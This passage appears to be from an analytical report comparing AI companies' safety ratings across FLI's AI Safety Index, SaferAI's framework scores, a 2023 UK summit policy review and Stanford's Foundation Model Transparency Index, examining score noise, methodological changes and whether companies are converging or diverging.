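Reviewers also disagree about how to treat missing evidence. In Governance & Accountability, FLI reports that some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others took into account that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. DeepSeek and Z.ai both fell from a D in this domain in December 2025 to an F in July 2026. A change in how reviewers treat missing evidence could produce such a drop, which lowers a company's overall score by about 0.17 points.

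The last two editions allow a rough estimate of the noise in the scores, because they used nearly the same indicators and shared six reviewers. If no company's practice changed between them, and every change in score was therefore error, the typical error in a single score would be about 0.03 for the three leaders and 0.26 for the other five companies. The second figure is probably too high, because some of those five companies' score changes reflected real changes in practice.

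With errors of that size, the change in the panel's level since 2024 would have a standard error of about 0.11, and the change in the gap between the groups would have one of about 0.22. The level rose by more than three times its standard error and the gap grew by about two and a half times its own, so random noise is unlikely to explain either change. The calculation doesn't account for changes to the index itself, which can push many scores in the same direction.

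Letters and ranks are less reliable than scores. In its July 2026 table, FLI gave OpenAI a downward arrow for losing 0.03 points, but gave none to Google DeepMind, which lost 0.07, or Alibaba Cloud, which lost 0.11, because their letter grades didn't change. In the text of the full report, FLI still called OpenAI's 2.28 a C+. Even the scores contain small discrepancies. The domain scores FLI published for Meta and Zhipu AI in 2024 average almost 0.02 points higher than their overall scores, a gap similar in size to OpenAI's loss.

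Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth and that xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. Meta's gain of 0.22 points and xAI's loss of 0.52 are more informative than their changes in rank, because only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in December 2025.

### Two domains account for most of the rise

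The overall scores hide large differences between domains. The table gives each panel member's grade in December 2024 and July 2026, and the approximate change in the panel's average.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Z.ai | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ → C+ | C → C+ | C → C+ | D+ → D+ | F → D- | D+ → F | 0.0 |
| Current Harms | B- → B- | D+ → C | C+ → C | D → D- | D → F | D+ → C- | −0.1 |
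| Safety Frameworks | D+ → B- | D- → C+ | D- → C | F → C- | F → D | F → D- | +1.3 |
| Existential Safety | D+ → D+ | D- → D+ | D → D | F → F | F → F | F → F | +0.1 |
| Governance & Accountability | C+ → B | D+ → C | D+ → C- | D- → D+ | F → F | D → F | +0.2 |
| Transparency, later Information Sharing | D+ → B+ | D- → B- | D → B- | F → D+ | C → D | C → D | +0.8 |

Safety Frameworks and Information Sharing account for about 90 percent of the rise in the overall level, while the average in the other four domains hardly moved. These averages are estimated by converting letter grades back into numbers, which loses the decimals, but the two domains' share is at least 70 percent whatever the missing decimals are. Both domains depend heavily on what companies publish, and both had their indicators replaced after the first edition.

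**Safety Frameworks** is the only domain in which all six companies' scores rose. In December 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks, although all six had pledged at the 2024 Seoul summit to develop them. Meta and xAI have since published theirs, bringing the total to five. Z.ai still has not, although its score also rose.

Meta's C- in July 2026 is better than Anthropic's D+ in 2024, which was the top grade in this domain that year. This is some evidence that the bar is rising, although the indicators changed and Meta was also keeping a promise made in Seoul. But the leaders also improved, and the gap between the two groups' letter grades in this domain grew from about 0.9 points to 1.2.

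Information Sharing distorts the comparison with 2024 more than any other domain. In the first edition, xAI and Zhipu AI had the highest scores for transparency, partly because they avoided the penalty for not engaging with the survey. Their high scores narrowed the panel's spread in 2024, which made the later widening look larger. Leaving this domain out of all four editions gives the following approximate figures.

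| Five domains only | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Spread | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Gap between groups | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The level still rises and the spread still doesn't fall. But the gap grows by only about 0.25 points instead of 0.54, and an increase that small is close to the error estimated above. We can therefore be fairly confident that the leaders' advantage did not shrink, but much less confident that it grew.

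**Existential Safety**, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, has stayed at the bottom throughout. The highest grade was a D+ in both 2024 and July 2026. (FLI writes that no company exceeds a C-, but its table contains no grade above D+.) Meta, xAI and Z.ai have received an F every time. In 2024 FLI reported that no company had an official strategy for keeping advanced AI controllable, and in 2026 reviewers still found "no explicit safety strategy" at the three leaders. Those companies scored higher than the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

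The average grade for **Risk Assessment** rose temporarily, then returned to its starting level. Anthropic and OpenAI both reached a B in December 2025 and fell back to a C+ in July 2026. Reviewers complained that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its tests, and that no company had run a trial measuring how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm. In the 2024 grading sheets, FLI had listed studies with human participants at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, though Google DeepMind's concerned persuasion. Several companies therefore appear to have stopped running such studies, a decline that the unchanged average does not reflect.

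Grades for **Current Harms** have risen and fallen. OpenAI's went from D+ to B, then C- and C, while FLI changed the benchmarks and later added incidents and military use to the assessment. In July 2026, reviewers pointed to lawsuits linking OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's products to self-harm and deaths. Alibaba Cloud did better on the safety benchmarks than the reviewers had expected.

In **Governance & Accountability**, one practice did spread from one leader to another, from OpenAI to Anthropic. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only rated company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and FLI noted that it did so only after press reports about its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. FLI advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to match it. Anthropic had promised to publish its policy by December, and had done so by July 2026. FLI's advice may have mattered as much as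 OpenAI's example.

### How FLI reads the four editions

FLI has not described any edition as showing convergence. In December 2024, it found large disparities in risk management and wrote that some companies had not taken "even the most basic precautions". This was the first edition, so FLI could not yet describe a trend.

In its July 2025 press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), FLI reported incremental progress by some companies but concluded that "the gap between firms is widening", because a few motivated companies were adopting stronger controls while others neglected basic safeguards. The gap in overall scores did grow, from 0.83 to 1.20. But without the transparency domain it grew only from 1.04 to 1.08, so nearly all of the apparent widening came from the domain that FLI had just replaced.

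On the results page for the December 2025 edition, FLI wrote only that the divide between the top three and the rest persisted. The press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), announced in its headline that the top performers had widened the gap. The scores support only the claim on the results page. In the fixed panel, the gap went from 1.20 to 1.22, and with DeepSeek included, it narrowed from 1.35 to 1.25.

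By July 2026 the tone was much harsher. FLI reported that the panel thought companies had failed to keep pace with their models' growing capabilities and were in several respects moving backward. The panel argued that weakened promises to pause development encourage "a collective race to the bottom, rather than to the top". Yet none of the leaders' scores fell by more than 0.07 points.

Reviewers may have seen the retreat but found enough improvement elsewhere to offset it. Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade rose from a C+ to a B- in the same edition in which one reviewer wrote that its retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Its framework had become more detailed, with provisions for outside review of its risk reports, but its promise to pause had become weaker, and the single grade covers both changes.

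## Ratings of risk management by SaferAI and others

SaferAI scores each promise in a safety framework separately, so its ratings can in principle show which parts improved and which got worse. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and applies it to the twelve companies that had published a framework, as they promised at the 2024 Seoul summit. The twelve include five of the six companies in FLI's fixed panel. The other, Z.ai, has no framework to rate.

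### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI took its criteria from risk management in older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. A company is supposed to decide how much risk it will accept, choose measurable signs that a model is approaching that limit, and set safeguards strong enough to stay below it. SaferAI checks frameworks for the parts of this procedure with 65 criteria in four dimensions, each of which counts for a quarter of the total:

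- **Risk identification:** whether the company covers known risks, searches for unknown ones, and works out step by step how a model could cause harm
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** whether it says how much risk is acceptable and turns that into thresholds for dangerous abilities and for safeguards
- **Risk treatment:** what the safeguards are, and whether the company keeps checking that they work
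- **Risk governance:** who decides, who can object, and who audits the result

SaferAI gives each criterion one of seven scores: 0% if the company never mentions the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for sparse details, 50% for adequate information with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for comprehensive detail, and 100% for exemplary practice. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained.

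The total is a weighted average. If s is a company's score on a criterion and w is that criterion's share of the total, then

T = Σ w · s

SaferAI publishes its weights, whereas FLI lets each reviewer choose them. For a few criteria, SaferAI takes the higher of two scores instead of averaging them. For example, a company that commits to strong outside verification of its security can earn full marks even if its own description of that security lacks detail.

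### One criterion for Meta and Google DeepMind

One criterion is whether a company has defined, at least in words, how much risk it will accept from each danger it covers. Meta scores 75% and Google DeepMind 10%. Stelling and colleagues count Meta's definition among the clearest. Meta sets its threshold at a model that "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario", and promises to stop development if it cannot reduce the risk enough. Google DeepMind writes that it assesses risk "holistically" and balances safety with innovation, but does not specify how.

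Two neighbouring criteria ask for the same limit partly or wholly in numbers. The table shows how the three scores feed into the total.

| Step | Weight in the next step | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk defined in words | 33% | 75% | 10% |
| Defined partly in numbers | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| Defined wholly in numbers | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Acceptable risk defined (the three above) | 80% | 28% | 3% |
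| Setting a limit (adds how the company chose it) | 35% | 22% | 4% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation (adds thresholds) | 25% | 30% | 18% |
| Total (adds the other three dimensions) | | 22% | 20% |

SaferAI does not list each criterion's share of the total, but it can be calculated by multiplying the weights. This criterion's share is 0.33 × 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.25, or about 2.3 percent. Meta's 65-point advantage on the criterion therefore adds 1.5 points to its total, which is most of its lead over Google DeepMind.

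By the same arithmetic, one broken promise may barely change a company's total. A policy to halt development when safeguards fall short is worth 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic scored 50% for the policy it had in 2025. Losing all of that credit would lower its total by 1.6 points, so the retreat that troubled FLI's reviewers would hardly be visible there. The criterion scores are more useful than the totals for tracking a particular commitment.

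### The rounds and their scales

Chow (2024) reported the first round of SaferAI's ratings for TIME in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*. In that round, SaferAI rated companies from 0 to 5 on how they tested their models for flaws, anticipated threats and reduced risks.

| Round | What SaferAI rated | Scale | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Frameworks, model cards and research papers | 0 to 5 | Anthropic 2.2 ("moderate"); OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak"; Meta and Mistral "very weak"; xAI 0 |
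| July 2025 | Frameworks only | 0 to 100% | Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 18% |
| December 2025 | Frameworks available in October 2025 | 0 to 100% | Twelve companies, from Anthropic at 35% (34% after revision) to Cohere at 8% |

Scores from SaferAI's first two rounds do not share a scale because, as Stelling and colleagues explain, SaferAI added criteria and stopped counting anything outside the frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) nevertheless calls the two rounds the same analysis. Comparing the scores directly would suggest sharp convergence. Anthropic's first-round score of 2.2 out of 5 is 44 percent of the maximum, so its lead over xAI would appear to have shrunk from 44 points to 17 in nine months.

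The change in evidence probably explains much of the fall in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores between those rounds. SaferAI wanted to remove the advantage that larger companies gained by publishing more research and model cards. Google DeepMind, whose 2024 score had been twice Meta's, objected to the July result on these grounds. In a statement quoted by Semafor, it said the report did not take all its safety efforts into account. Meta and xAI had the opposite experience, since each published a framework between the two rounds that SaferAI could credit.

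Anthropic's document had changed as well. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the second version to 15 October 2024, thirteen days after the TIME article, so the first round must have covered the original policy. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI objected that the second version replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with vaguer descriptions. Such a change could have lowered Anthropic's score even on the old criteria. Separating the two causes would require scoring the 2023 policy on the 65 new criteria.

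SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. By then Anthropic had replaced the policy that was in force during both 2025 rounds, so any change in its score could reflect the new policy, new rating criteria or both.

### The same documents with different scores

The July and December 2025 rounds share a scale. For the five companies in both, the average total went from 25.6% to 25.4% and the spread from 7.0 to 7.2 points, calculated from the published totals. The scores therefore neither converged nor diverged, but there was little room for change. The second round used documents from only three months later, and of these five companies, only xAI and Google DeepMind had revised theirs.

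The scores that make up the totals, however, changed a good deal. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and *Risk Identification* (2025) are grading sheets from July with scores on SaferAI's numbered criteria. They allow a comparison of two dimensions for the three companies whose frameworks stayed the same.

| | Risk identification, July | Risk identification, December | Risk analysis, July | Risk analysis, December |
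|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28% | 26% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 32% | 34% | 25% |
| Meta | 33% | 23% | 36% | 30% |

The average change is about six points, although none of these companies had issued a new framework. One reason is that SaferAI's criteria changed. In July it asked whether a company had defined acceptable risk in words for "most" risks, and in December for "all" risks. Meta's score on that criterion dropped from 90% to 75%. The July sheet also divides the search for unknown risks into more parts than the December one. The method therefore changed slightly between the two rounds, although Stelling and colleagues write that they keep it fixed so that outsiders can track companies over time.

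The three companies' totals nevertheless stayed at 35%, 33% and 22%. Either the other two dimensions rose enough to offset the losses, or FLI printed scores from an earlier draft. A steady total does not prove that SaferAI measured the same things in the same way.

In a later revision of the December paper, OpenAI's governance score fell from 39% to 35%, and that of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, fell from 42% to 38%. SaferAI finished the revision after Anthropic's third RSP appeared in February 2026, but still rated the older documents. The changes in scores are another sign of uncertainty in the ratings, so a two-point difference between companies' totals, such as the one between Anthropic and OpenAI, is very weak evidence of which has the better framework.

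### What changed in the documents

Stelling and colleagues learned more by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks. Google DeepMind's became less precise in September 2025. The earlier version described one danger as AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. The new version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates". The earlier version also named three internal councils that oversee the framework, which the new version replaced with an "appropriate governance function".

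xAI's revision of August 2025 weakened its promises too. In February it had committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards. In August it said only that it might show vetted experts the unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some situations, which became a statement that it "may" do so.

Scores on individual criteria are better evidence of movement than the totals, though some weakening is too slight, or starts too close to zero, to show up on SaferAI's scale. Stelling and colleagues say that Google DeepMind's revision lowered its score for defining acceptable risk. FLI's July sheet already shows 10% on the criterion for defining that risk in words, the same score as in December. A company at 10% can fall only to 0%, which SaferAI gives when a framework does not mention the subject.

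Several frameworks now let a company take competitors' models into account when setting safeguards or deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a model without comparable protection, and Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it justify a release by how little risk it adds to that of competitors' models. Anthropic's policy had a similar exception before the 2026 revision. Stelling and colleagues warn that if one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline by which the others judge themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counters that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage, which is similar to Anthropic's argument for its third RSP. The companies have become more alike in this respect, but SaferAI marks them down for it.

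OpenAI also dropped its continuing search for kinds of catastrophic risk not yet on its list, which was part of its first framework but not the 2025 version. Nine of the twelve companies now score 0% for identifying unknown risks, and the other three score no more than 10%.

### A company that copied every best practice

SaferAI also scores an imaginary company whose framework contains the best existing version of everything. For each of the 65 criteria it takes the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved, then combines these scores with the usual weights:

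C = Σ w · max(s)

The result is 54%, three times the median company's 18%. Anthropic, with the highest real score, would gain 20 points by copying its peers.

This composite captures differences between companies that the spread of total scores can miss. Suppose two companies are rated on two equally weighted criteria, and one scores 60% and 0% while the other scores 0% and 60%. Both total 30%, so they appear to have converged completely, although neither has adopted anything from the other. Taking the higher score on each criterion gives a composite of 60%, and the 30-point gap between it and each total is what each company has not adopted from the other. If the two frameworks were equally good on every criterion, the composite would equal the totals.

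Developers with similar total ratings can score very differently on individual measures. Amazon's total in the December paper is 18% and xAI's is 17%, but Amazon scores 74% on measures to stop intruders from stealing or misusing models, and xAI scores 0%. Anthropic and OpenAI also have similar totals but differ widely on governance. OpenAI scores 90% for a group that advises management on safety decisions, against Anthropic's 10%, and 90% for a board committee that can reverse those decisions, against Anthropic's 25%. Anthropic scores 75% for having an executive responsible for its policy and 75% for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that receives its safety reports. OpenAI scores 0% on both.

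OpenAI may have followed Anthropic in publishing a framework, but it did not copy these arrangements. Anthropic is the only company with a dedicated executive of this kind, and eight of the twelve score 0% on that criterion. The closest thing to a shared governance practice is a procedure for deciding whether to proceed with a model, for which ten companies score at least 50%. These scores are much stronger evidence that companies have adopted a common form of document than that they have adopted the leader's standards.

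The four dimensions differ in how much there is to copy.

| Dimension | Median company | Composite | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem with governance is that AI companies have not adopted existing practices. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, and AI companies could have them too. The low composite score for risk analysis may instead reflect a lack of methods. In the December ratings, every company scores 0% for expressing acceptable risk wholly in numbers. A race to the top could spread good governance quickly if companies wanted it, but some company would have to express acceptable risk this way before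 others could follow its example.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. G42, for example, scores 90% for having a management committee devoted to AI risk, far more than any other company. NVIDIA leads on risk culture, with regular safety drills and interviews in which engineers can point out early signs of danger. Such companies may have better ideas, or, as Stelling and colleagues also suggest, they may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

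SaferAI's composite takes the highest score on each criterion, so adding a thirteenth company can raise it but never lower it. Errors also push it upward, because an overgenerous score is more likely to be the highest. If the best company drops a practice, as OpenAI did with its search for unknown risks, the difference between the composite and the median can shrink because standards have fallen, leaving less for other companies to copy.

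The composite rose from 52% in the first version of the paper to 54% in the revised version because of a corrected calculation, not a change in practice. The first version used 30% for risk analysis, which was Meta's score for that dimension. The revised paper uses 39%, the result of taking the best score on each criterion, as the definition requires.

### Why SaferAI rates promises

SaferAI scores companies on what they write in their frameworks, but a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

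SaferAI accepts this limit for two main reasons. First, companies publish very different amounts of research, and model cards vary in depth even within one company, so a rating that counted everything would partly measure how much each company publishes. Second, a framework commits a company to keep doing something, whereas a paper or model card describes what it did once. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic researchers published a study in which testers looked for harmful behaviour with few instructions about what to look for. SaferAI asks whether a company should still get credit for such work if its current policy doesn't mention it, and gives Anthropic 0% for identifying unknown risks.

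That is a reasonable way to grade a commitment, but readers can easily mistake the scores for measures of effort. Anthropic, for example, may search for unknown risks today without promising to. Stelling and colleagues reply that companies with strong practices have little reason to hide plans that are not sensitive. They add that a safety team that cannot influence a company's public commitments may also have little influence over its decisions. The second argument is plausible for a company with many safety researchers and a poor framework, but the ratings provide no way to test it.

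When a rating is based on promises, it is also easier for a company to improve its score by rewriting a document. SaferAI tells each company what it would need to add for every criterion, and hopes that public comparisons will push companies toward shared standards. As with FLI's advice, scores could therefore rise across companies in response to the rating itself. Some of the improvement could still be real, because employees, journalists and regulators can hold a company to a specific promise.

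### A rubric without grades and a single assessment

In 2024 researchers at GovAI proposed a rubric for grading AI companies' safety frameworks, which partly addresses the gap between what companies promise and what they do. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Two concern effectiveness: whether the framework would keep risks low if the company followed it, and whether it would still do so as circumstances change. Three concern adherence, including whether the company can realistically follow the framework and whether those in charge have the power and resources to apply it. The last two cover transparency and outside scrutiny.

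The GovAI researchers designed the rubric but did not use it to grade any companies. Stelling and colleagues think such broad criteria give companies too little guidance, so they check for specific items, such as safety margins and numerical thresholds, rather than judging whether a framework is robust. Their approach is easier to repeat, but the GovAI rubric lets a grader mark down a detailed framework that the company is unlikely to follow.

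UC Berkeley's April 2026 risk-management assessment compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with high-priority practices for general-purpose AI and found that they followed these to varying degrees, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). It called for stronger documentation and controls in areas including risk assessment and the management of models after release. The finding fits the uneven adoption in SaferAI's ratings, but a single assessment of four companies cannot show whether the differences between them are growing or shrinking.

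## The 2023 starting point and later checks on transparency

SaferAI and FLI began their series in late 2024, more than a year after the first safety framework was published. By then, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own frameworks in response, which Anthropic cites as evidence of its influence. Those frameworks are therefore reflected only in the starting scores of both series.

### What a late start hides

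Counting frameworks shows how much the starting date matters. Score each of the six companies in FLI's fixed panel 1 if it has published a framework and 0 if it hasn't. When a share p of the companies have one, the level is p and the spread is

S = √[p · (1 − p)]

| Date | Companies with a framework | Level | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 0 of 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| October 2023 | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
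| December 2024 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| July 2026 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.37 |

For this practice, a series that starts in December 2024 shows upward convergence, one that starts in October 2023 shows a higher level with the same spread, and one that starts in August 2023 shows divergence. The result depends on the start date in this way for any practice that companies adopt one at a time, because the spread grows until half of them have adopted it and then shrinks. FLI happened to start when the spread of this practice was at its maximum, which makes convergence easier to find.

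In another respect, the late start works against Anthropic's claim. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their frameworks because Anthropic had, FLI's series leaves out the clearest gains from Anthropic's example. The series also cannot show whether the gap between those three companies and the rest already existed in 2023.

### Safety policies for the UK summit

Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the British government asked several AI companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists one area as "responsible capability scaling", a plan for managing risk as models become more capable, which is roughly what a safety framework contains. MIRI, a research institute that studies catastrophic risks from AI, published a commentary, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*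 (2023), which names seven companies that received the request.

On 27 October the companies published their answers, and the government published a list of 42 practices that it wanted frontier developers to follow. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a Cambridge-led group of 15 researchers, quickly compared the two. They scored every company except Inflection, giving 2 points for each practice that the company's policy clearly met, 1 for each that it might meet and 0 for each that it did not. At least two people checked each score.

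| Company | Share of the 84 points | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Controls and audits of training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Scaling policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Scaling policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | Security of model weights; preventing misuse |

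These scores average 69%, with a spread of 12 points. Four of the companies also appear in FLI's first index, in the same order: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta. The gap between Meta and the other three therefore predates FLI's series.

The review also offers some evidence about who was following whom. About a month after Anthropic published its framework, Google DeepMind said it was preparing one, and OpenAI had by then announced a team to lead its own. Both may have been reacting to Anthropic or to the government, which had just asked every company for such a plan.

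The scores measure how well a company answered a government's questions in writing. Anthropic seems to have lost points because it took a question about data to mean only users' data. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers suspected was worded too vaguely. They would have given Anthropic's 82% a B, whereas its score in FLI's first index corresponds to a C. This difference doesn't show a decline, because the reviewers graded the share of listed practices a company met, while FLI's panel graded how adequate the company's precautions were.

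### How the transparency index works

In the same month, a Stanford-led team published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that companies can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's three editions.

Each edition has 100 indicators, and a company gets one point for each item it discloses adequately. An indicator consists of a name, a short definition and notes on what counts as adequate disclosure. One indicator, for example, is whether a company discloses the measures it takes to stop people stealing its model weights. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model; the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and how people use it after release. Two members of the team score every indicator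 independently, and the company can then contest the result or disclose more.

The index measures openness, which is only loosely related to safety. A company gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for publishing tests of its model's risks. Only ten of the 2025 indicators are listed under risks and model safeguards, although a few others, such as those on risk thresholds and whistleblower protection, also relate to safety.

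| Edition | Companies | Who prepared the reports | Indicators | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | Original 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the team for the other six | Revised 100 | 41 | 95 |

The team used the same indicators in May 2024 as in 2023, so new indicators can't explain the rise. But in 2023 the team searched for what companies had already published, while in 2024 it asked them to fill in a report, where they could disclose things for the first time. Companies disclosed new information for 16.6 indicators on average, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to these disclosures.

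The public did learn more. Several companies revealed how much computing power they had used. Companies earned other points more easily, for example by confirming that they had not used human labour to create training data. The index prompted both kinds of disclosure, and no company needed to follow another's example.

### Why the average fell by 17 points

By December 2025 the average was almost back to where it had started. Companies were also less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted (74 percent) submitted a report, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 (30 percent) did. One company said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit a business selling to enterprises.

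The team rated nine companies in both years, and seven of them scored lower in 2025.

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 | Change since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not rated | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | not rated | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67–75 | 66 | −1 to −9 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
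| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | not rated | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The range for AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is derived from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which reports that the company's score fell by less than 10 points. A few of the other scores come from adding or subtracting the changes that Wan and colleagues report.

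Most of the fall in the average came from changes in which companies the index scored. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined with an average of 21.5, while the five companies that dropped out had averaged somewhat over 60. The nine that stayed lost 5 or 6 points on average, about a third of the overall fall.

Non-participation explains part of what remains. In 2025, companies that prepared their own reports scored 54 on average, and those whose reports the team prepared scored 25. But companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive in general. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something already public, such as open weights or a change log. Companies that had prepared reports scored 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others scored 3.5. Secrecy therefore seems to account for some of the gap between 54 and 25, but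 probably not all.

Anthropic and Mistral had prepared their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Without them, the average for the other seven companies fell by only 1 or 2 points. That figure hides a lot of movement, because IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, gained so much that they offset most of the others' losses. The five remaining companies lost about 11 points on average. Among all nine, the spread more than doubled, from somewhere between 8 and 10 points to 23. (Stanford has partnerships with IBM and Google, which Wan and colleagues disclose and say had no effect on the scores.)

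The effect of the revised indicators is harder to separate out. Nine stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 are new. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point with any clear description of what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Others became easier to meet. The team now accepts the five largest sources of data instead of all of them, and gives a point to a company that lacks a piece of information but names the supplier that has it. Nobody has scored the 2024 reports on the 2025 indicators, so the net effect is unknown.

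The best evidence of a real decline comes from companies that answered the same question in both years. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta had said it trained on 16,000 chips of a particular type, but in 2025 it gave only the type. It also released no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's flagship model had open weights in 2024 but not in 2025.

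These are examples, and Wan and colleagues do not count the gains and losses across the nine unchanged indicators. They show that some companies became less open, but not how much of OpenAI's 14 points or Meta's 29 would have remained if the indicators had stayed the same.

### Five large developers became more alike

Six companies appear in all three editions of the index, so it has a fixed panel that begins in 2023, which FLI's series lacks. The figures below are calculated from the published scores.

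| Panel | Measure | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | Level | 35.8 | about 53 | 43.0 |
| | Spread | 14.0 | 9–11 | 11.3 |
| Without AI21 Labs | Level | 38.0 | 49.6 | 38.4 |
| | Spread | 14.4 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Without AI21 Labs and Amazon | Level | 44.5 | 51.8 | 38.3 |
| | Spread | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

From 2023 to 2025 the six companies pass the test for upward convergence, since their level rose by 7 points and their spread fell. But the rise depends entirely on AI21 Labs, which gained 41 points and is not one of the large developers that the debate is about. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, became much more alike but no more open, as their level in 2025 was within half a point of their level in 2023.

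Amazon, which scored only 12 in 2023, accounts for much of this narrowing. Excluding Amazon too leaves the four companies that FLI also tracks, and their level fell by 6 points.

Anthropic ranked fourth of the six developers in openness in 2023. It has since overtaken Meta and OpenAI, but only after their scores fell, and its latest score is still below what either of them had in 2023. By 2025 Anthropic disclosed 13 things that OpenAI did not, while OpenAI disclosed two that Anthropic did not.

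All five large developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest the developers' scores are similar because these companies want to avoid a particularly low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. If that is right, public rankings discourage large companies from being unusually secretive without making them compete to be the most open.

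The companies differ much more on the ten indicators about risks and safeguards than in their total scores. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI earned seven points each, Google three, Meta one and xAI none. This resembles the divide in FLI's index, except that Google is closer to Meta than to the other two leaders. We can't compare these scores with 2023 because the team has since merged or replaced most of these indicators.

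### Fixed indicators for open models

Wan and colleagues expected a 2026 edition to record more disclosure about training data, since EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of it. When Islam and Zaman (2026) surveyed the field in October 2026 in *What Carries Forward?*, the latest edition they cited was still the 2025 one. Their own study avoids two of the index's problems by applying 24 of the 2025 indicators to both old and new models and by relying on published documents, so it didn't need companies to take part.

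The indicators cover pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. A chatbot first scored 41 releases, and both researchers then checked every score. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, disclosure fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. Google's Gemma models scored 5 points, then 5, then 4, and successive DeepSeek models fell from 6 to 3. Meta's Llama models fell from 10 to 6 before rising to 8.

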